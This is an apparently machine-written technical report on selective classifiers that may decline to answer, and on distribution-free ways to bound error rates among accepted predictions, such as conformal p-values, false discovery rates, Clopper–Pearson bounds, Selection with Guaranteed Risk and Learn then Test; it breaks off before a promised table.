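# Distribution-free control of error rates among the predictions a classifier accepts

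## Classifiers that can decline to answer

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit for a scanned character, a diagnosis for an X-ray, or "will repay" or "will default" for a loan application. A selective classifier may also decline to answer. A bank might let one decide the clear applications and pass the doubtful ones to a loan officer, as Pugnana, Perini and colleagues suggest in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024). The bank needs to know how often the model errs on the applications it does decide. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed methods that put an upper limit on this error rate. The methods work with any model, however opaque, and with data of any distribution, but they need labelled cases that resemble the new ones in a specific statistical sense.

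### Error against acceptance rate

A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The predictor f maps an input x to a label, and the acceptance rule g maps x to 1 (answer) or 0 (withhold). Most acceptance rules set g(x) = 1 when a confidence score reaches a threshold. The score can be any number computed from the input, with higher values indicating more trustworthy answers. The acceptance rate, P(g(X) = 1), is the share of inputs that get an answer. The selective error, P(f(X) ≠ Y | g(X) = 1), is the probability that the predicted label differs from the true label Y when the classifier answers.

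Suppose a classifier has answered ten cases whose true labels are now known. The table below sorts the answers by score. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that row's score, so that the classifier gives that row's answer and all those above it.

| Rank | Confidence score | Answer | Acceptance rate | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 of 1 (0%) |
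| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| 3 | 0.96 | right | 30% | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| 4 | 0.93 | wrong | 40% | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 6 | 0.84 | right | 60% | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 7 | 0.77 | right | 70% | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 9 | 0.61 | right | 90% | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| 10 | 0.52 | wrong | 100% | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.96 to 0.52 increases the number of answers from three to ten and the number of mistakes from zero to three. The error rate can fall as the threshold drops. The mistake at 0.93 raises it to 25%, and the next three answers, all correct, lower it to 14%. If the score had ranked every correct answer above every mistake, the classifier could have answered seven cases without error.

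Ten cases are poor evidence about the next ten, though. A classifier that errs 30% of the time gets three answers in a row right about one time in three (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so the three correct answers in the top rows are weak evidence of a low error rate. Selective error is defined over the whole population of inputs, while the share of accepted predictions that are wrong varies from batch to batch. The expected value of that share is the false discovery rate, one of several error rates that a method might bound.

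On larger samples, the error rate seems to fall more smoothly as the classifier declines more inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Their network got about 6.5% of the images wrong when it had to answer them all. On about 5,000 test images, it got 4.9% of its answers wrong when it answered 96% of the time, 2.6% when it answered 90% of the time, and 0.9% when it answered 79% of the time, which is roughly a seventh of the original error rate.

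A designer can fix the acceptance rate and minimize the error, or cap the error and maximize the acceptance rate. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods for the first problem on 44 datasets and found no clear winner, and most methods did not differ by a statistically significant margin. The bank has the second problem, where knowing that the cap holds is harder than finding a good score.

### The reject option

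The idea dates from the early machines for reading cheques. C. K. Chow gave it a mathematical form in two papers, both reprinted in Ashok Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). In 1957 Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the best way to recognise magnetic-ink characters when the print has deteriorated and the reading device is noisy. His design had one channel for each character and one for rejection, and the machine chose the channel with the lowest expected loss.

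Chow (1970) studied the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Let m(x) be the probability of the most likely label given the input x. Chow's rule answers when m(x) ≥ 1 − t and rejects otherwise, and no other rule with the same error rate rejects less. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has a loss of 0, then t is the loss from a rejection. Each accepted input has a chance of error of 1 − m(x), which is at most t, so the selective error, the error rate among accepted inputs, is also at most t. (Chow counted errors as a share of all inputs, so he wrote the bound as t times the acceptance rate.) Even this rule rejects some inputs that it would have labeled correctly.

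Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone, without checking any answers. These results require the exact probabilities m(x), but Chow acknowledged that designers don't fully know the underlying distributions in most recognition tasks. The rest of the subject is largely a response to that problem.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field its present name and its standard plot, a curve of risk (selective error) against coverage. They used "coverage" to mean the acceptance rate, as does most of the selective classification literature. In conformal prediction, coverage is the probability that a set of labels contains the true one, and this report uses the word only in that sense. El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied the requirement of zero error, which a classifier can meet trivially by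 rejecting every input. They showed that for linear classifiers, under some distributions, this is the only way to meet it, even when a perfect linear classifier exists.

### Why a score of 0.99 is not a 1% error rate

Neural network classifiers usually end in a softmax layer. The network computes a raw number z for each label, and the softmax turns these numbers into positive scores that sum to one:

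$$s_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest softmax output is the most common confidence score, but it may not equal Chow's m(x). If the raw numbers for two labels differ by 2.3, the larger one gets a score of 0.91. Doubling all the raw numbers raises that score to 0.99. The classifier still gives the same answers and makes the same mistakes, but its apparent chance of error falls from 9% to 1%.

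A confidence score can be read as the probability that a prediction is correct if the classifier is calibrated. *CalCErt* (2026), a paper on medical image classifiers, gives the usual definition of calibration: among predictions with confidence t, a fraction t are correct, for every t between 0 and 1. Accepting only predictions with a calibrated score of at least 0.99 would therefore keep the selective error at or below 1%. Ordinary training does not guarantee calibration, and measured scores can be too high or too low. In *ADD-Net+* (2026), a network that stages Alzheimer's disease from brain scans was mildly overconfident at scores of roughly 0.4 to 0.55, underconfident around 0.6 to 0.7, and close to accurate from 0.75 upwards.

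Language models can also state their confidence as a number, but that number can be unreliable. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave its confidence as about 98 out of 100 while getting about 82% of its answers right, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the cleaner of two test conditions. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models assign up to 26% more confidence to their own answer than to the identical answer presented as a user's. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. The same score therefore goes with different error rates on different material, which makes it hard to set one threshold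 for all of it.

A calibration set consists of n labelled cases that played no part in training. We run the classifier on these cases and use the labels to count how many of its answers above any given threshold were wrong. Because we count errors instead of trusting the score, the score doesn't have to be a probability. It only has to put the cases in a useful order, which Geifman and El-Yaniv note is all that selection requires.

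Training cases are unsuitable for this purpose because the model has already been fitted to them. In a 1968 paper, Lachenbruch and Mickey built linear classifiers on 288 simulated samples and estimated each one's error rate on the same sample used to build it. The estimate missed the true rate by more than 20 percentage points in 88 of the 288 samples, and they judged the method far too optimistic when samples are small.

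### Exchangeability and the rank of a new score

An error count from old cases is informative about new cases only if the two are alike. Conformal methods assume that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order is shuffled. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, and also for some dependent data.

Two scans drawn at random without replacement from a file of 100, of which a classifier gets 10 wrong, are exchangeable but not independent. They are not independent because the chance that the classifier gets the second scan wrong is 9/99 if it got the first wrong and 10/99 otherwise. They are exchangeable because "wrong, then right" has probability (10/100)(90/99), which equals the probability of "right, then wrong", (90/100)(10/99). The same is true of the scans when a hospital shuffles a finite archive, labels part of it and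 runs the classifier on the rest. Scans may not be exchangeable if the hospital calibrates on last year's and applies the threshold to this year's.

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the scores of the calibration cases and Sₙ₊₁ the score of a new case. Conformal methods rely on the fact that if these scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

For any rank k, exactly one of the n + 1 scores S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁ has that rank, so their probabilities of having it add up to 1. Swapping any Sᵢ with Sₙ₊₁ swaps their ranks but leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so all n + 1 probabilities are equal. Each is therefore 1/(n + 1).

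With 99 calibration scores, the new score has a 1% chance of being the largest of the hundred and a 5% chance of being among the five largest. These probabilities are over the draw of the calibration set and the new case together; for a particular calibration set, they may be higher or lower. The result is "distribution-free" because it assumes only exchangeability and holds for every data distribution, every sample size and every model, however poor.

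The score function has to be fixed without looking at the calibration labels. If a developer tunes it on those labels, it fits the calibration cases better than the new case. The new score is then no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores, so the proof fails at the step that swaps them.

### p-values and prediction sets

A p-value is a number computed from data that is rarely small when a stated hypothesis is true. Precisely, P(p ≤ τ) ≤ τ for every τ between 0 and 1. The rank fact supplies one almost for free. Let large scores mean "unusual", and let the hypothesis be that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. Count the scores that are at least as large as the new one, include the new one itself, and divide by n + 1:

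$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}$$

If two of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, p = 3/100. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this p-value remains valid when scores are tied, since ties can only make it larger. With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so with 18 cases it is always above 0.05, however unusual the new case is.

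For an input x, a prediction set C(x) contains one or more possible labels, such as {benign} or {benign, malignant}, with coverage P(Y ∈ C(X)) of at least 1 − α for a chosen error level α. One construction scores each pair of input and label by how unlikely the model finds the label, for instance as one minus its softmax score. It sorts the n calibration scores from smallest to largest, takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and includes in C(x) every label that scores no higher. If the position exceeds n, the set must contain every label. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. The set misses the true label of a new case only when that label's score ranks above 90th among the 100 scores, which has probability at most 10%. Coverage is an average over all inputs, so it does not by itself limit the error rate to α among the inputs that a classifier chooses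 to answer.

### Validity and power

A selection method is valid if its error bound holds, and powerful if it accepts many of the correct answers. A classifier that withholds every answer is valid but has no power, because it accepts none of the correct ones.

The quality of the confidence score affects only the method's power. If the scores in the table of ten are replaced with random numbers, the rank proof still holds, because random numbers are exchangeable too. But the accepted answers are then a random sample of all the answers, with an expected error of 30% at any threshold, so a valid method with a 10% target has to withhold nearly everything. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that any score function gives prediction sets the promised coverage, but a poor one can make the sets too large to be informative. Geifman and El-Yaniv similarly note that their guarantee holds for every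 score, but a badly skewed one can leave the bound far from the user's target.

The choice of score matters in practice, as shown by a comparison of two scores for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One score was the largest softmax value. The other measured how much the network's output varied over repeated runs with random units switched off. When 60% of images were accepted, the error rate among them was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the variation score.

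## Which error rate is being bounded

Suppose the bank's classifier decides 400 of 1,000 loan applications, gets 20 of those 400 wrong, and passes the other 600 to a loan officer. It has made mistakes on 2% of all applications and on 5% of those it decided. Either number could appear in a report as "the error rate", but a method that keeps the rate among all applications below a target may leave the rate among decided applications far above it.

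### Errors among all cases and errors among accepted ones

The 2% estimates the probability that the classifier accepts a case and gets it wrong. This is the product of the acceptance rate and the selective error:

$$P(g(X)=1,\ f(X)\neq Y) = P(g(X)=1)\times P(f(X)\neq Y \mid g(X)=1)$$

In the example, 0.02 = 0.4 × 0.05. If the classifier had decided only 40 applications and got 20 wrong, the left side would still be 0.02, but the selective error would be 0.5.

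*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) recommends the left-hand quantity for users with a fixed budget for errors. If it is at most α, the expected number of wrong answers accepted among m new cases is at most αm. A lender that can tolerate 20 wrong decisions per 1,000 applications could use either version of the classifier. A laboratory that pays for a follow-up experiment on every compound it selects needs a bound on the error rate among accepted cases, because it wastes money in proportion to the share of its selections that are wrong.

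### Coverage does not protect the selected cases

Coverage is also an average over all cases, so it can badly mislead someone who acts on only some of them. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) showed this with 41,127 compounds that laboratories had screened for activity against HIV, of which about 3% were active. Jin and Candès trained a small neural network on 60% of the compounds, calibrated prediction sets on another 20%, and applied them to the remaining 20%, about 8,200 compounds. They then selected every compound whose prediction set was {active}, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

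About 80% of the compounds selected using 90% prediction sets were inactive, whereas a chemist might expect only about 10% to be. With 99% prediction sets, more than 35% were still inactive.

The prediction sets had almost exactly their target coverage. Every set in this experiment was either {active} or {active, inactive}. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so every miss was an inactive compound with the set {active}, which is a false selection. Suppose 300 of 10,000 compounds are active. Coverage of 90% allows 1,000 misses. If 250 of the active compounds also get the set {active}, the chemist selects 1,250 compounds, and 1,000 of them (80%) are false selections. Coverage is still 90% because the other 8,750 compounds have two-label sets, which count as correct but don't distinguish active compounds from inactive ones.

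A better model would hardly help as long as the sets miss the true label as often as the coverage level allows. Even if it found all 300 active compounds, 1,000 of the 1,300 selections (77%) would still be false. Coverage of 99% allows 100 misses, so at least 25% of the selections would be false. Reducing that to 10% would require about 99.67% coverage, even with every active compound found. The right level depends on how many compounds are active and how many of those the model can find, which the chemist doesn't know in advance.

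The Bonferroni correction is a crude way to extend the coverage guarantee to the selected compounds. With m compounds and a tolerated level q, the chemist can use prediction sets with coverage 1 − q/m. Each compound then has at most a q/m chance of being a false selection, so the chance of even one false selection in the batch is at most q. For 1,000 compounds and q = 20%, the prediction sets need 99.98% coverage. Jin and Candès found that this correction had much less power than their method, which applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to conformal p-values and allows a chosen share of false selections.

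### The error rate in a batch

Let R be the number of answers that the classifier gives in a batch of m new cases, and V the number of those that are wrong. The false discovery proportion is

$$\mathrm{FDP} = \frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}$$

The maximum in the denominator makes the FDP zero when R is zero. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this proportion, FDR = E[FDP]. The name comes from testing many scientific hypotheses at once, where a "discovery" is a hypothesis that the tests support. For a selective classifier, a discovery is an accepted answer.

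*A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (Rava, Sun and colleagues, 2021) connects the misclassification rate to the false discovery rate (FDR), using the example of a mortgage lender that can approve an application, refuse it or ask for more information. The paper's "false selection rate" is the expected share of wrong decisions among the definite ones. If the lender never asks for more information, this is the ordinary misclassification rate. If only approvals count as selections, it is the FDR of hypothesis testing. The paper also aims to bound this rate within each protected group. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) uses the same definition for text. In one application, a model writes X-ray reports, and a report counts as an error if it does not agree closely enough with a human expert's.

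The FDP in a particular batch can be much higher than the FDR. In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, Song, Jin and Candès (2026) argue that a researcher with one dataset has little use for an average of 10% over hypothetical datasets. The researcher may prefer to know that the FDP is below 20% with 90% or 95% probability. Song and colleagues therefore compute upper bounds on the batch's FDP that hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

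The marginal FDR, E[V]/E[R], is the expected number of errors among accepted predictions divided by the expected number of acceptances. If the acceptance rule is fixed and all m cases come from one distribution, then E[V] is m times the probability of accepting a case and getting it wrong, and E[R] is m times the acceptance rate. The m cancels, so the marginal FDR equals the selective error.

According to Storey's *The Positive False Discovery Rate* (2003), Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg considered this ratio when they introduced the FDR in 1995, but rejected it because a batch may contain nothing worth finding, as when a library has no active compounds. Every selection from such a library is false, so the ratio is 1 however rarely the rule selects anything, and no method can guarantee to keep it below a target. The FDR in that case is the probability of selecting anything, which a method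 can keep low. Storey thought that an error rate should be 1 when every selection is false, and that nobody is interested in batches without selections. He proposed the positive FDR, E[V/R | R > 0], which averages the FDP only over batches with at least one selection.

Opinions also differ on which of these rates is easier to control. All of them are harder to bound than an average loss over all cases, because they have a random number of acceptances in the denominator. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points this out for the selective error. In *Large-scale Multiple Testing*, Nie and Wu (2023), who work with known distributions, consider the marginal FDR simpler than the FDR because a ratio of two expectations is easier to handle than the expectation of a ratio. Bai and Jin, who assume only exchangeability, find that the FDR allows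 practical methods, while the selective error can be difficult to control with a finite calibration set.

### When the rates agree

In large batches, the choice often makes little difference. Suppose that the threshold is fixed, the cases are independent, the selective error is e and the acceptance rate is a. If the classifier accepts k cases, each of them is wrong with probability e, so the expected share of errors is e for every k above zero. Storey used this argument to prove that the positive FDR equals the selective error in batches of any size. The FDR is smaller, because it also averages in the zeros from empty batches:

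$$\mathrm{FDR} = e \times P(R>0) = e \times \left(1-(1-a)^m\right)$$

With e = 10% and a = 5%, the classifier accepts at least one prediction in 40% of batches of ten, so the FDR is 4%. In batches of 100, it accepts at least one 99.4% of the time, so the FDR is 9.9%.

The FDP needs a larger batch to settle near 10%. A batch of 100 has about five accepted answers, and with exactly five the FDP can only be a multiple of 20%. A batch of 10,000 has about 500 accepted answers, and its FDP is usually within three percentage points of 10%.

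This agreement depends on the cases being close to independent. *Optimal test statistic under normality assumption* (2023) cites a 2002 result by Genovese and Wasserman that, for independent tests, the gap between the FDR and the marginal FDR shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of tests. According to the same paper, the two need not converge when correlations are widespread. If all the scans in a batch come from one faulty scanner, the errors occur together, and a larger batch does not average them out.

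### A rule that usually selects nothing

A rule can also have a low FDR because it often selects nothing, which counts as zero error. Suppose a rule selects nothing in nine batches out of ten. In the tenth, it selects 20 of 100 cases and gets 10 of them wrong. Its FDR is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, even though half of the cases it selects are wrong.

The positive FDR shows the problem because it leaves out the empty batches and comes to 50%. The marginal FDR is also 50%, since the rule makes an average of one error and two selections per batch. The selective error for a case drawn at random from all the batches is 50% too. The probability of accepting a case and getting it wrong is only 1%, so a bound on that rate would not reveal the problem.

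Whether a rule satisfies a high-probability bound on the FDP depends on δ, the allowed probability of exceeding the bound. If the FDP exceeds 5% in one batch out of ten, the rule fails a requirement that the FDP be at most 5% with probability at least 95% (δ = 0.05), but passes if the required probability is 90% (δ = 0.1).

Storey gives a milder case in which the FDR is 10%, half of the batches have a selection, and the positive FDR is therefore 20%. Storey also names a 1998 paper that confused the two rates. A useful check on any reported FDR is to divide it by the share of batches with a selection, which gives the positive FDR.

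Nie and Wu found that optimizing for the FDR can produce a rule that selects either every case or none. They simulated 5,000 cases, of which about 75% would be false selections, with only weak evidence to tell the good cases from the bad. Among rules with an FDR of at most 30%, they looked for the one that minimizes the expected share of good cases among those it does not select. In theory, the best rule for large batches selects everything with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Its FDR is 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%, but whenever it selects, about 3,750 of its 5,000 selections are wrong. The best rule that doesn't randomize also selected either all 5,000 cases or none, depending on the data.

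Larger batches don't lower the marginal FDR here, which is 75% at any size because the rule accepts or rejects all the cases together. When Nie and Wu made the evidence stronger, the best rule selected close to 1,400 cases every time. They also note that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure behaves like a fixed threshold in large batches. Its FDP then settles near a constant, as long as the evidence is strong enough for some threshold to meet the target.

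### One calibration set or the average over many

A further distinction applies to every rate above. The acceptance rule depends on the calibration set D, so its selective error does too. Call it err(D). A method can bound the average of err(D) over calibration sets, or it can bound err(D) itself for most of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{err}(D)] \le \alpha \qquad\text{or}\qquad P_D\big(\mathrm{err}(D) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

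Many hospitals might buy the same classifier and each calibrate it once on their own patients. If the selective error is 3% at nine out of ten hospitals and 23% at the rest, the average is 5%, and the first guarantee holds with α = 5%. But the error rate at the remaining hospitals stays at 23% for as long as they keep their thresholds, which don't change from one patient to the next. The second guarantee, with α = δ = 5%, rules this out because it allows at most one hospital in twenty to exceed 5%.

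A hospital that calibrates once would therefore want the second guarantee. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) make this argument about coverage in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. The usual theorem describes average coverage when the user keeps recalibrating on fresh data, which Kladny and colleagues consider infeasible in clinical practice. Because the theorem holds for calibration sets of any size, it may encourage clinics to calibrate on very few cases.

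They tested this on images of colon tissue, which a model had to sort into nine types. With a 90% target and calibration sets of 10 images, average coverage was above 90%, as the theorem requires. But 19% of those calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, while none did when the sets had 200 images.

The 19% is close to the result of a simple probability calculation. With n = 10 and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the score at position 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, which is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of the population, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

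For larger calibration sets, Colombo (2026) shows in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* that, with n calibration cases, the probability of coverage falling more than γ below its target is at most exp(−2nγ²). With 600 cases, the probability of a shortfall of more than five percentage points is therefore at most 5%. This bound is conservative, since Kladny and colleagues saw no such shortfalls with 200 cases.

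Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the same problem for detecting cases that do not resemble a reference set. They interpret 1 − δ as the share of researchers for whom the guarantee holds, if each starts from a different dataset. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) also recommends attention to this distinction when one reference set is used to screen many future cases. The stronger guarantee usually reduces power, because the p-values have to be larger. For a batch of cases, guaranteeing each p-value separately is not enough to control the FDR for the calibration set in hand, according to *Beyond Validity* (2026). Bates and colleagues construct p-values that are valid at every threshold simultaneously, with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets.

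Neither guarantee fully replaces the other. If the average error is at most 5%, Markov's inequality implies that at most a quarter of calibration sets can have an error of 20% or more, which is not very reassuring. The second guarantee does not limit the error for the unlucky fraction δ of calibration sets, so it bounds the average only by α + δ. The average is a sensible target for a company that measures new calibration compounds for each library it screens, because good and bad calibration sets then even out over its projects. Even if a hospital has a good calibration set and a selective error of 5%, about 9% of its batches of ten accepted answers will contain at least two errors.

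The table lists the rates for a predictor f and an acceptance rule g. R is the number of accepted answers in a batch, and V is the number of those that are wrong.

| Rate | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | P(Y ∈ C(X)) | Over all cases, how often does the prediction set contain the true label? |
| Probability of being accepted and wrong | P(g(X) = 1 and f(X) ≠ Y) | What share of all cases will get a wrong answer? |
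| Selective error | P(f(X) ≠ Y, given g(X) = 1) | When the classifier answers, how likely is it to be wrong? |
| False discovery proportion (FDP) | V / max(R, 1) | What share of the accepted answers in this batch is wrong? |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | E[V / max(R, 1)] | What is the average FDP over all batches, with empty ones counted as zero? |
| Positive FDR | E[V / R, given R > 0] | What is the average FDP over batches with at least one accepted answer? |
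| Marginal FDR | E[V] / E[R] | If many batches are pooled, what share of the accepted answers is wrong? |

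## Certifying a confidence threshold with high probability

A hospital that calibrates once needs a bound on the selective error of the threshold it will use, and the bound should fail for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. The bound is easiest to obtain if the hospital picks the threshold before looking at any calibration labels.

### One threshold, fixed in advance

Suppose the hospital decides to accept diagnoses that score at least 0.9. It runs the classifier on n labelled cases drawn independently from its patients. Of these, k score at least 0.9, and e of those k diagnoses are wrong. Let R be the selective error at this threshold. Given k, the accepted cases are independent draws from the population of accepted cases, so each diagnosis is wrong with probability R, and e has a binomial distribution with parameters k and R. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models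 with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) gives the full proof.

C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the standard upper limit for this situation in 1934. It is the error rate U at which a result this good, or better, would have probability exactly δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{k}{j}\, U^j (1-U)^{k-j} = \delta$$

If R is greater than U, the chance of seeing e or fewer errors is below δ, so the hospital's calibration set contains unusually few errors. This happens for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets, so R ≤ U with probability at least 1 − δ.

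With no errors, the sum has a single term, (1 − U)ᵏ = δ, and U = 1 − δ^(1/k). For k = 300 and δ = 0.05 this gives U = 0.0099, so 300 accepted cases without an error are enough to certify a selective error below 1% (the minimum is 299). One error in 300 raises U to 1.6%. To certify 1%, the hospital needs 473 accepted cases with one error, 628 with two, and 773 with three. These numbers count only accepted cases, so if the classifier answers half of its inputs, 300 accepted cases require about 600 labels.

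Cruder formulas need many more accepted cases here. Hoeffding's inequality, which Dong and Shinnou also tried, gives the bound e/k + √(ln(1/δ)/2k). With no errors in 300 cases, the bound is 7.1%, and certifying 1% would take about 15,000 accepted cases without an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the exact binomial bound is the tightest possible for a single classifier tested on a labelled sample.

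The binomial formula needs independent cases, a stronger requirement than exchangeability. Predictions on several scans of one patient tend to be right or wrong together, so 300 scans of 30 patients are weaker evidence than 300 scans of 300 patients. Balaji (2026) deals with this by using one answer per problem in *Certified by Abstention*, a study of when to accept language models' answers to mathematics problems.

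### Searching for a threshold on the same data

The hospital rarely knows a good threshold in advance. If it computes U at many thresholds and keeps the lowest one at which U is within the target, the guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose a classifier's score is unrelated to whether its predictions are correct, and its true selective error is just above 1% at every threshold, so any certificate of 1% is false. With δ = 0.05, a test on the 299 highest-scoring cases passes if none of them is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. If the hospital also tests the top 473 cases, where one error is allowed, the chance that at least one test passes rises to 7.6%. Adding the top 628 raises it to 9.3%, and adding the top 773 raises it to 10.7%. Each extra threshold is another chance to pass by luck, and with unlimited data and thresholds a false certificate becomes practically certain.

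Some published methods search in this way. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans every calibration score with uncorrected exact bounds, and therefore claims no finite-sample guarantee. Dong and Shinnou prove a guarantee for a fixed grid of thresholds, corrected for the grid's size. However, the algorithm in their experiments scans all the calibration scores at the full δ and keeps the loosest threshold that passes, even if stricter ones failed. They incorrectly call this fixed sequence testing, which must stop at the first failure. Most of their test error rates were below target, but for one language model the algorithm found a threshold in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data, and test error in those splits averaged 5.5% against a target of 5%.

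### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, limits the number of thresholds it tries. It sorts the calibration cases by score and runs a binary search, starting at the middle score. If the exact bound at each threshold is below the target, the search moves to a lower threshold that accepts more cases, and otherwise to a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so with n calibration cases the search ends after K = ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, or 13 for 5,000 cases.

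Each step computes the exact bound with δ/K in place of δ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of K events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. So if each bound fails with probability at most δ/K, all K hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm returns the last threshold it tried and the bound at that threshold. That bound can be above the target if the last test failed, so a user who needs the bound to meet the target should keep the last threshold that passed.

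The calibration data affect the choice of threshold in two ways, but the proof applies the binomial formula at each step as if the threshold had been fixed without them.

Every threshold is itself a calibration score. Balaji shows that this is harmless if the threshold's rank r is fixed in advance, there are no ties, and the case at rank r is left out of the error count. If that case has score t, the r − 1 cases above it are independent draws from the population scoring above t, so the number of errors among them is binomial. Selection with Guaranteed Risk includes the case at rank r in the count. This is safe if cases scoring exactly t are wrong at least as often as those scoring above t, which is expected of a sensible score but not guaranteed.

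The other is more serious, because the search's next rank depends on the labels. The search moves to a looser threshold when the stricter one had few errors, and the same cases then count again at the looser threshold. Low error counts are therefore over-represented among the calibration sets that lead the search to a given rank, so the binomial formula no longer describes these counts.

For thresholds fixed in advance, dividing δ by K is still enough if the selective error never falls as the threshold drops. Call a threshold bad if its selective error exceeds the target, and consider the first bad threshold to pass its test. The bad thresholds tried before it all failed, and the good ones all passed, because a failure would have sent the search to stricter thresholds, all of which are good. So up to this point the search has tried the same thresholds it would have tried using the true error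 rates. That sequence doesn't depend on the calibration data and contains at most K thresholds, so a union bound over K tests is enough.

However, selective error can fall as the threshold drops. Without the assumption, the union bound must include every threshold the search could have reached. With 5,000 calibration cases, that is up to 5,000 thresholds instead of 13. For a 1% target and δ = 0.001, the minimum number of error-free accepted cases rises from 943 to 1,535. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) still uses the original version, applying the binary search with δ/K to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

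Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with δ = 0.001. With a 1% target and about 5,000 calibration images, their CIFAR-10 classifier answered 78.6% of the test images with an error rate of 0.92%. On ImageNet, they used about 25,000 calibration images and counted an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels. With a 2% target, a ResNet-50 network answered 59.4% of the test images with an error rate of 1.9%, a result they called unprecedented in 2017. When only the top label counted, it answered 26% with the same target.

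The test errors met their targets, but the reported bounds are lower than the formula gives. At the 1% target, the CIFAR-10 threshold accepted 78.2% of the calibration images, or about 3,911, of which 0.79% (31) were wrong. The exact bound for these counts is 1.3% at δ = 0.001, and 1.5% after dividing δ by 13, but the paper reports 0.99%. For the ImageNet result, the same calculation gives about 2.3%, where the paper reports 2%. The experiments are good evidence that the method selects well, but the calibration counts do not support the stated levels with 99.9% confidence.

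### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, turned the search for a threshold into a problem of testing several hypotheses at once. The user fixes a grid of N thresholds before seeing the calibration data. Each threshold λⱼ has a null hypothesis, Hⱼ, that its selective error exceeds α, so rejecting Hⱼ certifies the threshold. If λⱼ accepts kⱼ calibration cases with eⱼ errors, the p-value is the chance of doing at least this well with an error rate of exactly α:

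$$p_j = P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(k_j, \alpha) \le e_j\big)$$

This is equivalent to the exact bound, since pⱼ ≤ δ exactly when U ≤ α. The next step is to combine the N tests so that the probability of certifying any bad threshold is at most δ. The user can then pick any certified threshold for any reason, including its performance on the same calibration data, because with probability at least 1 − δ all the certified thresholds are good. Users usually choose the one that accepts the most cases.

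The Bonferroni correction certifies every threshold with pⱼ ≤ δ/N. It is valid by the union bound but conservative. Neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same cases, so their tests tend to pass or fail together, yet the correction still divides δ among all N tests.

Fixed sequence testing avoids splitting δ among the thresholds. The user fixes their order in advance, normally from strictest to loosest, and tests each in turn at the full δ. The procedure stops at the first failure and certifies the thresholds that passed.

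Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for multiple tests because only one test can produce the first mistake. Let λ* be the first threshold in the order whose selective error exceeds α. Every earlier threshold has selective error at most α, so certifying it is correct. The procedure can certify λ* or a later threshold only if λ* passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. No correction for searching over thresholds is needed because λ* depends only on the order and the true error rates, not on the data. The argument doesn't require error to rise steadily as the threshold drops. A poor order reduces power, but the guarantee still holds.

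The table gives an example with five thresholds and 1,000 invented calibration cases, for α = 5% and δ = 0.05. The Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/5 = 0.01.

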